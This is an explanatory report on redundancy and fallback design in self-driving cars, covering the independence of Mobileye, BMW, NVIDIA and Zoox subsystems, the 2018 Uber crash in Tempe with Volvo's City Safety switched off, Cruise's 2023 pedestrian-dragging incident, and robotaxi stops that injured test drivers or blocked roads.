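In November 2024, Mobileye published a paper on its safety architecture, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024). The paper's two main requirements are that a self-driving system go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and that it eliminate unreasonable risks. A company following these requirements must also disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

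The second requirement exists because a good average can hide errors that no careful driver would make. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a talk by Shashua at the CES trade fair in 2025, gives the example of a baby lying on the road. If a car reliably fails to recognize the baby, engineers can reproduce the error on a test track and must eliminate it. PGF is meant for rare errors that nobody can easily predict or reproduce. This division makes sense because a reproducible blind spot may well affect all three systems, in which case redundancy would not help.

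Mobileye divides perception between a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem. It states on its safety methodology page that the probability of both missing a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. If each misses 1 object in 1,000, both should miss only 1 in a million. The company could then test each subsystem against a much less demanding target instead of collecting enough data to test the combination directly.

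Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. The PGF theorem assumes this independence, so it cannot be evidence for it. Neither the announcement nor the methodology page gives the number of objects that both subsystems missed.

Mobileye tries to keep its subsystems from failing together. According to its *True Redundancy*, each subsystem has to detect everything relevant and build a full model of the surroundings, and the camera subsystem can drive on its own. The company also uses different algorithms for the same task within each subsystem. For example, one recognizes vehicles by their appearance and another locates them by triangulating between cameras. These measures should reduce shared errors, but they don't show how many remain.

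Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 in March 2026. A safety management system covers how a company organizes its safety work, so the recommendation does not measure how often both driving systems fail together.

### Why separately trained systems can fail together

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, uses a similar design. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a main channel that combines data from all the sensors and also accounts for comfort. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels each calculate safety limits. If the car violates the limits of two or more channels, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

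The paper illustrates the reason for this with a simplified example, in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. To keep the risk acceptable, the car may fail to avoid it no more than 5 times in 10 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful trials, which is impractical on a test track. With a two-out-of-three vote and independent errors, each channel could fail about once in 2,450 encounters, since

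3 × (1/2,450)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

By the same reasoning, a few thousand trials per channel would be enough. The vote also reduces false alarms, because one sensor that detects a ghost object cannot trigger emergency braking by itself.

The channels in this example are neural networks. To make simultaneous failures less likely, the developers train them on independent datasets and check their shared training tools for errors. Independent datasets help keep a mistake in one dataset, or a trigger that an attacker has planted there, from affecting every network. The networks can still fail together because they encounter the same road. For instance, radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car.

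*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that a sensor's performance depends strongly on the situation, which makes the situation itself a common cause. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of three systems errs in 1 case in 1,000 overall, but that all the errors occur in the same difficult 1% of scenes. In those scenes, each system errs 10% of the time. Even if the errors there are independent of each other, the PGF rule fails in

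3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the difficult scenes. Over all driving, this is 280 errors in a million, compared with 3 in the original calculation. No single scene defeats all three systems every time. They just find the same scenes hard.

Developers can check whether two systems tend to err on the same inputs by running both on the same recorded data. If each system errs on 1,000 of a million inputs and the errors are independent, both should err on about one input. If both err on 50, joint errors are about 50 times as common as independence would predict. Developers cannot learn this from the two error rates alone, however precisely they measure them.

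Joint failures are rare, so confirming directly that they are rare enough could require about as many trials as the redundant design was supposed to save. BMW's framework is meant to avoid this by modeling what the channels have in common. The developers list factors that might affect detection, such as rain or the angle of the stopped vehicle, and vary them in track experiments. They then estimate each channel's performance under given conditions and simulate the combined risk. A factor with a weak effect still belongs in the model if it affects several channels. The model may omit a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

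Designers can also make the second system less like the first. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a learned perception path with its own voter, backed by a deterministic path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms. This should help if learned models share a weakness, although fog or a blocked view can still affect both paths.

Diversity does not necessarily make development cheaper. Under ISO 26262, engineers can lower the integrity level of redundant parts only if the parts are independent and each one meets the original safety requirement by itself. BMW's individual sensor channels are too uncertain to meet it alone, so they all have to keep the original level.

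### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies the DRIVE AV driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes it as two parallel "stacks", or complete sets of driving software. An end-to-end AI stack handles the core driving, while a classical stack adds redundancy and safety guardrails. Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, adds in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy extends across sensing, planning and execution.

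Neither post explains how the car chooses between the two. The most specific account is in RoboHorizon's report on a demonstration drive, *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). It says the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, and cites Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, as saying that the AI's path is usually the one picked.

The public descriptions are compatible with two ways of handling conflicts between safety and comfort. If the car combines them in one score, it could choose a smooth path over a slightly safer one. If the classical stack acts as a guardrail, the car would first discard every path that breaks a safety limit and consider comfort only among the rest.

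Three systems can settle a disagreement by majority vote, but a car with only two needs another way to tell which path is right. If the classical stack both checks the AI's path and supplies the alternative, it acts as both Guardian and Fallback, and a single perception error can affect both roles. For example, if the stack places a parked car half a meter too far to the right, it may reject the AI's correct path and steer too close to the parked car. This is the fourth row of the PGF table, except that both failures have the same cause instead of two independent ones.

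The two stacks also share hardware. RoboHorizon reports that the entire system runs on a single NVIDIA Orin chip, so a defect in the chip could disable both stacks. Kani mentions hardware redundancy in the wider vehicle platform but does not specify which parts of the CLA have a backup.

The CLA's system is currently a Level 2 driver-assistance product, so the driver has to correct it if both stacks fail. The car was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, but this is weak evidence about the two-stack design. The rating also covers crash protection, and the driver-assistance features Kani lists as part of the assessment are functions such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping.

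The choice between the stacks will matter more when no driver is supervising. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes a similar pair of stacks in a Level 4 S-Class intended for future robotaxi and chauffeur services.

### Zoox's collision avoidance system

Zoox gives its second system a narrower task. A company job notice, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes a Collision Avoidance System that is "parallel and complementary" to the main AI. It uses raw sensor data to detect and react to imminent collisions along the intended driving path. According to The Next Web (2026), this second system runs its own perception and can veto a trajectory that the main AI has planned.

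A fail-safe controller with its own perception may detect a pedestrian that the main AI has missed. Its task is also simpler than that of a complete driving system, because it has to detect solid obstacles in the vehicle's way but doesn't have to choose a lane at the next junction.

However, the job notice lists deep learning alongside geometric, interpretable algorithms, so the system is not a purely conventional safety layer like the one in Perception Simplex. The learned part may improve detection in dense city traffic, but it is harder to verify and could share weaknesses with the main AI. The system and the main AI also appear to use the same sensors, since the notice gives the vehicle's sensor suite as the source of the data.

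Testing such a system is difficult because it is most useful in situations that rarely occur. In its safety case, Zoox (2026) acknowledges that a risk measure based on severity and likelihood is not sufficient for rare collision avoidance scenarios. The company therefore keeps a separate set of tests in which, as The Next Web reports, the robotaxi must at least match a competent human. Zoox also uses simulations to search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then weights the results by how often the fleet encounters those conditions.

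A recall shows why the area covered by a second system matters. In May 2025, Zoox reported that a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the American road safety regulator NHTSA, mentions a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that system reacts only after contact. A collision checker that concentrates on the path ahead might not help either, because the person may be outside the area it examines.

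### Driving on after an error

A second system that can drive has an advantage over one that can only stop. Hanselaar and colleagues tested this in simulation by introducing errors into the main channel. In some tests it missed an object or put it in the wrong place, and in others it planned an unsafe trajectory. They compared their Safety Shell with three other designs:

- **Switching to a fallback planner:** the simplest design disengaged the main channel as soon as its safety channel predicted a collision, and could not continue the trip.
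- **Combining free space:** a design that drove only where both channels saw free space could continue after missed or misplaced objects. It had to stop when the main channel planned an unsafe trajectory.
- **Restricting the main channel:** a design that limited the main channel's movements but had no additional planner failed to reach its destination in two tests with a pedestrian walking in the lane. It could keep the car from hitting the pedestrian but could not plan a way around.

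A second system that can plan a way around a pedestrian is also harder to verify. Ackermann doubts that a second complete driving system could handle situations that the first cannot. This doubt is weaker if the two systems use different sensors and methods, because one may then succeed where the other fails.

It also matters why the second system has taken over. If the Guardian rejects one bad trajectory, all three systems are still running, and the car can return to the Primary once its plans are valid again. If the Primary's computer has failed permanently, the Fallback is driving without a backup and should end the trip soon. If both driving systems run on one chip and it fails, neither can stop the car, so a robotaxi built this way would still need a separate stopping module.

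## The Uber crash in Tempe and the disabled factory braking system

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90, had two systems that could brake for a pedestrian: Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) and Volvo's own collision avoidance system, City Safety. City Safety switched off automatically whenever the ADS was driving, as it was that evening.

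The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. According to the report, the operator supervising the vehicle was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

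### How the software lost track of the pedestrian

The vehicle was traveling at 71 kilometers per hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
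| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Can no longer steer around her; one-second delay begins |
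| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel |

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its classification and previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was. It was not designed to predict that people might cross away from a crosswalk.

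Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and started again with one, which was not enough to show movement. Three positions, each a meter closer to the vehicle's lane, would have shown that someone was crossing. Without that history, the software predicted that Herzberg would stand still or move along the next lane. It detected the danger only when she was already in the vehicle's path.

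### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. It then responded as follows:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during this second, but no alert told her to.
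2. If the vehicle could still avoid the collision within the braking limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

Uber called the first step "action suppression" and told investigators it was meant to prevent extreme maneuvers after false alarms. An early report, Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), gave the similar reason of reducing erratic vehicle behavior.

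The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what this design cost. When the delay began, the vehicle was traveling at 19.3 meters per second and was about 22 meters from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 meters per second squared, its impact speed would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 meters per second,

or 29 kilometers per hour instead of 63. But the limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that the vehicle needed more than a second to reach full force. Without the delay but with this limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 kilometers per hour. The 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the recognition of an emergency were a greater loss.

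The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system expected to produce false alarms. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, which left the operator as the main protection in the most dangerous situations.

### Why City Safety was off

City Safety warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. It could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds of up to 69 kilometers per hour. It had its own sensors and software and was built by a different company, so in principle it was more independent of the main system than many of the fallbacks described earlier, although it was not designed to end a trip in a minimal risk condition.

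City Safety was available when a human drove the test vehicle, but not when the experimental system did. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to make this happen automatically. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies considered the systems incompatible for two reasons:

- **Radar interference:** Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals.
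- **No priority rule:** the brake module had no way to decide which command to follow if both systems asked it to brake.

Streetsblog reported that Uber officials also said the Volvo had been designed for a human driver and that its automatic braking was not compatible with Uber's system at the time.

Uber broke no federal safety standard by disabling City Safety, because none required automatic emergency braking. But the NTSB found that disabling the system removed a layer of safety and made testing on public roads riskier, because Uber had not replaced everything City Safety could do.

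### What Volvo's simulations found

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video recordings. They assumed the driver did nothing.

City Safety would have issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations, the vehicle slowed down enough for Herzberg to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 kilometers per hour.

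These results do not mean that City Safety had an 85% chance of saving her. The 20 variations cover a range of possible movements, but nobody knows how likely each one was. The simulation also made several favorable assumptions:

- The sensors worked perfectly, although it was night, Herzberg was wearing a dark coat and her bicycle had no side reflectors.
- She walked in a straight line at a constant speed.
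- Uber's system was not running, so its radars could not interfere and its commands could not conflict with Volvo's.

The results are also better than City Safety's published limits would suggest. The system could reduce the vehicle's speed by up to 45 kilometers per hour for a pedestrian. The vehicle was traveling at about 70 kilometers per hour when the simulated braking began, so a reduction of 45 would have left it at about 25, not below 16 as in the simulation. The vehicle was also traveling slightly faster than the system's maximum speed for detecting pedestrians. The published limits may be conservative, but the manufacturer ran the simulation itself, so the difference is a reason for caution about the results.

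Physical tests provide some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, replicated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and the car avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 60 kilometers per hour.

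Together, these results make it likely that a standard XC90 would at least have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. They do not show what would have happened if Uber had left City Safety on in its modified vehicle, or how often the system would have braked unnecessarily during normal test drives.

### Two controllers on the same brakes

Unnamed safety experts cited in techyes' *Uber self driving crash death reason ntsb dcouments* (2019) thought that disabling City Safety probably made sense, because two uncoordinated controllers can create hazards that neither would create alone.

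If Uber's system requests gentle braking for a turn while City Safety requests an emergency stop, the brake module needs a rule for choosing between them, and every simple rule has a drawback.

| Rule | If City Safety is right | If City Safety is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Latest command wins | Braking may alternate between gentle and hard | Braking may alternate between gentle and hard |
| Hardest braking wins | Emergency stop | Unnecessary emergency stop |
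| Uber's system wins | City Safety cannot help | No effect |

Unnecessary stops were a reasonable concern. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Traffic behind the vehicle was therefore a real risk, although the records do not show that sudden braking caused these collisions.

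Uber's software and City Safety might also have conflicted if both had been active. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, Uber's software planned to steer around Herzberg. In Volvo's simulation, City Safety started braking a tenth of a second later. One system might have been steering to the right while the other braked hard. A tire has limited grip for steering and braking combined, and a steering plan based on the vehicle's current speed can become outdated once the vehicle brakes. In this case, the combination might still have been better than doing almost nothing, but the companies had not designed the two systems to work together.

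Radar interference could also have affected the vehicle throughout the trip, not just in emergencies. Although the two systems had separate sensors, each system's radar signals could corrupt the other's measurements. Switching on City Safety without changing the radars might therefore have made Uber's detection less reliable.

These are good reasons not to run both systems without coordination, but weaker reasons for testing at up to 72 kilometers per hour with neither City Safety nor an equivalent replacement. Uber could have resolved the conflict first, given its own system the same emergency braking abilities, or tested at lower speeds with a second operator. It had stopped using a second operator about five months before the crash.

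### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Its internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. When testing resumed on December 20, 2018, the company had made these changes:

| Feature | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
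|---|---|---|
| City Safety | Off while Uber's system drove | Always on |
| Uber's radars | Same frequencies as Volvo's | Different frequency |
| Conflicting brake commands | No priority rule | Priority depends on the circumstances |
| Response to an emergency | One-second delay, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No delay, and hard braking even if it only reduces the severity |
| Maximum build-up of braking | 5 meters per second cubed | 20 meters per second cubed |
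| Object with a new classification | Previous positions discarded | Previous positions kept |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No assumed intention to cross | May intend to cross |
| Supervision | One operator | Two operators and a camera that monitors the driver's attention |
| Maximum test speed | 72 kilometers per hour | 40 kilometers per hour |

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 meters away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle, so it does not show how well the software would handle a different pedestrian on another road.

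Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. However, at the time it was testing only on a loop of about 1.6 kilometers in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 kilometers per hour. At higher speeds, the software has to react to objects farther away, where it is harder to tell a real hazard from a false one.

### Independence without authority over the brakes

The crash shows that an independent system provides no protection if it is not allowed to act. City Safety had its own sensors, software and developer, but it shared the brakes with Uber's system, and the companies had not decided which system had priority. They avoided the conflict by switching City Safety off. Kopetz's architecture uses a selector to settle priority in advance.

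A priority rule alone would not have been enough. The radars would still have interfered with each other, so the companies also had to fix the sensors. And if the rule had always favored Uber's system, the brake module could have rejected City Safety's braking commands during the one-second delay, and the result might have been the same even with both systems on.

Uber and Volvo later agreed on a rule under which the system with priority depends on the circumstances. This avoids the drawbacks of always favoring one system, but it is harder to verify than a fixed rule because something in the vehicle has to assess the circumstances correctly. The NTSB does not list the circumstances in which each system has priority.

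The crash also had causes other than the disabling of City Safety. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The commentary site Visual Expert criticizes the agency for not listing the faults of Uber's driving system as contributing factors.

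The decision to disable City Safety is harder to defend because the operator's job was to monitor the automation. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at this, and that they become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer. An automatic braking system does not have this weakness, and it would have been most useful while the operator was looking at her phone.

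## Stops that caused harm or blocked roads

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco braked but still hit a pedestrian, then stopped with her underneath it. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. It then began a minimal risk maneuver to get out of traffic and dragged her about 6 meters (20 feet).

The most detailed account is in two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Cruise hired both firms and supplied much of their evidence, but several of their findings are unfavorable to the company.

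### From the impact to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street side by side on a green light. A pedestrian crossing the road ahead against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
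|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 kilometers per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane while the car is 6.55 meters from the point of impact |
| −0.3 | Cruise's software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at about 30 kilometers per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
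| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, and later reaches 12 kilometers per hour |
| 3.8 | Traction control intervenes because she is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Software detects a mismatch in the wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

The Cruise car could hardly have avoided the first impact, because it would have had to start braking by the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened before driving on.

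The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, too short for a remote worker to look at the camera images and keep the car where it was. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one remote assistant saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

### Why the car moved off again

Cruise's software had a collision detection subsystem, which chose the car's response after a crash. It worked roughly like this:

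1. It registered a collision when signals from the car's sensors exceeded a threshold.
2. It looked up where the driving software had been tracking nearby objects just before the impact, and used this to estimate which side of the car had been hit.
3. It estimated how likely the collision was to have injured someone, based on the location of the impact, the type of object and other factors.
4. It ordered an emergency stop for a more severe collision or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over, for a less severe one.

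The error arose in the second step. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar detected only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car. The subsystem classified the event as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over.

The software had also stopped recognizing her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because, after a collision, it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a person. Cruise's engineers had made no similar allowance for uncertainty about where the object was.

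The dangerous pullover was also unnecessary, because the car was already in the outermost lane, where the maneuver was supposed to take it. A second error, a wrong label for the lane's edge in the car's digital map, led the software to reject that location and look for another.

The maneuver thus relied on the same perception system that had just failed. The car lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, used the resulting data to determine that it could move, and then could not reliably detect that she was underneath. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

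No separate fallback made these decisions. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. A fallback like Safe Halt, which takes over only when a component reports a fault, would not have activated. Even a fallback with its own lidar might have missed someone lying on the ground directly in front of the car. Perception Simplex, for instance, guarantees detection only of obstacles above a certain height.

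A much simpler check finally stopped the car. The software detected that the left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others and treated this as a malfunction. This check needs no view of the surroundings, but it did not respond until about four seconds after the car moved off, two seconds after traction control had intervened. If the car had been programmed to stop at the first sign of unusual resistance after a collision, it would have dragged the pedestrian a shorter distance. Such a rule would cause few unnecessary stops, because it would apply only just after a crash.

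### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem to fix the defect and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on October 2.

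The company did not explain in the filing how the update achieves this. The update might locate the pedestrian more accurately or keep the car stationary whenever her location is uncertain. The second would be more robust because it would still work if the car lost track of someone in a different way.

An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles (16 million to 160 million kilometers). Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. At the estimated rates, we would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance, with a 5% to 39% chance of at least one. The crash is compatible with the estimate but fits the higher rate better.

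Even the lower rate would matter for a large fleet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in seven months. Over that distance, a fleet with Cruise's defect would have had between one and ten such collisions.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles also suspended Cruise's permit over the pullover, saying that the maneuver may have caused further injury and that Cruise had not disclosed it. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first meetings with the regulators but relied on a video to show it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The law firm found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead them. Many of Cruise's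 leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024).

Zoox's recall in May 2025 involved a similar danger but a milder outcome. According to the report filed with NHTSA, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox paused its driverless operations and prepared a software update within a week. In both cases, the car moved after a collision without keeping track of a person on the ground beside or beneath it.

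### Braking for no good reason

Uber delayed emergency braking in Tempe because it worried about false alarms. Injuries to test drivers at other companies show that this concern was legitimate, but it did not justify the delay.

Sudden braking and swerving by Waymo and Zoox test vehicles led to at least 24 reported injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* summarizes these results, which come from the news site TechCrunch's 2026 review of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency.

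According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking in Phoenix. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking abruptly for road debris that did not exist.

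Zoox's drivers also described "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts down the whole automated system and the vehicle stops suddenly. One employee told TechCrunch that this could happen even at high speed. When a car brakes for imaginary debris, its driving software is still running and can release the brakes once the perception error disappears. After a complete shutdown, the software can no longer adjust the braking to the traffic behind.

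The reports do not establish whether a separate fallback or part of the main system applied the brakes in these events. Shutting down may have been the right response to some of the internal problems, since driving on with an unreliable computer could have been worse, but the injuries came from the way the vehicle stopped. A gentler stop would have required a fallback that kept working after the shutdown or a braking force chosen in advance to suit the traffic, as in Beyerer and colleagues' hydraulic system.

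Zoox replied that it takes injuries to its workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that there were very few injuries compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Waymo said safety was its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. These distances give useful context but don't show how many of the stops were unnecessary, since a fleet could brake for imaginary objects every day and still have a low injury rate.

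The injury figures are limited because they include swerving and, according to Gizmodo, some Waymo incidents at service depots. Many of the test vehicles were modified cars, such as the Toyota Highlander, not the purpose-built robotaxis that carry passengers. A shutdown may have different effects in a robotaxi. Zoox's robotaxi, for example, has redundant brakes and an independent emergency brake. But Zoox drivers reported that their Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that robotaxi passengers have experienced sudden stops too.

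### The traffic behind

Sudden braking can also injure people in other vehicles. Suppose two cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour). The first brakes at 9 meters per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7. To avoid a collision, this driver needs a gap of

20 × 1.5 + 20²/(2 × 7) − 20²/(2 × 9) ≈ 36 meters.

If the first car brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the limit for Safe Halt, the car behind needs a gap of about 11 meters to avoid hitting it. A driver following one second behind has a gap of 20 meters, so they would hit the first car only if it made the hard stop.

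Fortune (2024) reported on an investigation of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly and been hit from behind by motorcyclists. In December 2022, NHTSA also opened an investigation of hard braking by Cruise's cars. A recall followed, and Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

A car that has already stopped is also a hazard. Understanding AI describes a crash involving a Waymo that had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A pickup truck lost control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain. Understanding AI examined 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos, including this one, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A car can stop on a freeway for many reasons, so the crash is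 weak evidence about fallbacks in particular, but it shows how serious an encounter with a stationary car can be at freeway speed.

### Stops that block the road

A stop can do harm without any collision. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of automated vehicles that had stopped in the wrong place or failed to respond to people directing traffic. Their examples include:

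- **San Francisco, 2023:** the city's transportation agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked cars, buses and streetcars.
- **North Beach, San Francisco, 2023:** around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a neighborhood with narrow streets. They could not move out of the way, and traffic built up around them.
- **Austin, during severe weather:** several robotaxis pulled over because of the weather but partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. Police officers had to move them.
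- **Austin, 2026:** a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a mass shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved it by hand. The shooting left three people dead and 14 in the hospital.

Pulling over does not always clear the road. During the storm in Austin, the cars left their lanes, or at least tried to, but stopped where they were still in the way.

The North Beach incident illustrates the different problem of several robotaxis stopping together. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but ten may block every route through a neighborhood. Engineers usually calculate the risk of a fallback for one car at a time, which makes a stop in the lane seem only a minor disruption. But cars in a fleet run the same software and often rely on the same maps, wireless network and remote staff. If one of these fails, many cars may stop at once. Giving each car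 its own separate fallback doesn't prevent this kind of common-cause failure. An attacker who can trigger the fallback remotely could also stop many cars at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. Tandon and colleagues describe automated vehicles that stopped abruptly in a power outage, forcing human drivers to swerve around them.

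Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The blackout caused a surge in these requests, and some cars had to wait for an answer. On this account, the waiting cars' main systems were working, and no separate fallback had taken over.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a remote assistance team can become overloaded. Tandon and colleagues mention an operator with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. If each request takes half a minute, the team can answer 140 per minute. It can easily keep up with 1,000 cars that each need help once an hour, since they send about 17 requests per minute. But if the traffic lights fail and all 1,000 cars ask for help in the same minute, the last car waits about seven minutes. While it waits, it may block an intersection, which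 can delay other cars and cause further requests.

The figures for request times and fleet size are invented, but the problem is real. Companies can plan staffing around independent requests from individual cars, but a blackout makes the requests arrive together. A power failure may also disrupt the wireless network that carries the requests.

A separate stopping computer would not have helped here, since the cars had already stopped. They needed a way to leave the intersection without waiting for permission. For example, a car that had received no answer after 20 seconds could follow the rules for a four-way stop and proceed if its own perception system detected a clear gap, or at least pull over on the far side. This would restore traffic faster but remove a check that Waymo had considered worthwhile.

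### What *When Stopping Fails* proposes

Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual approach to minimal risk conditions considers the danger of a collision but largely ignores what a stationary car does to its surroundings. Their remedy is to let people influence what the car does next. They divide it into three parts:

- **Perception:** the car should recognize police officers, road workers and their gestures. One system they cite identified traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. The car could also receive data on roadwork and lane closures directly from public agencies.
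- **Planning:** the car should be able to follow a spoken instruction such as "pull over at the curb". It would first estimate whether it had understood the instruction, whether the speaker had the authority to give it, and whether the maneuver was safe.
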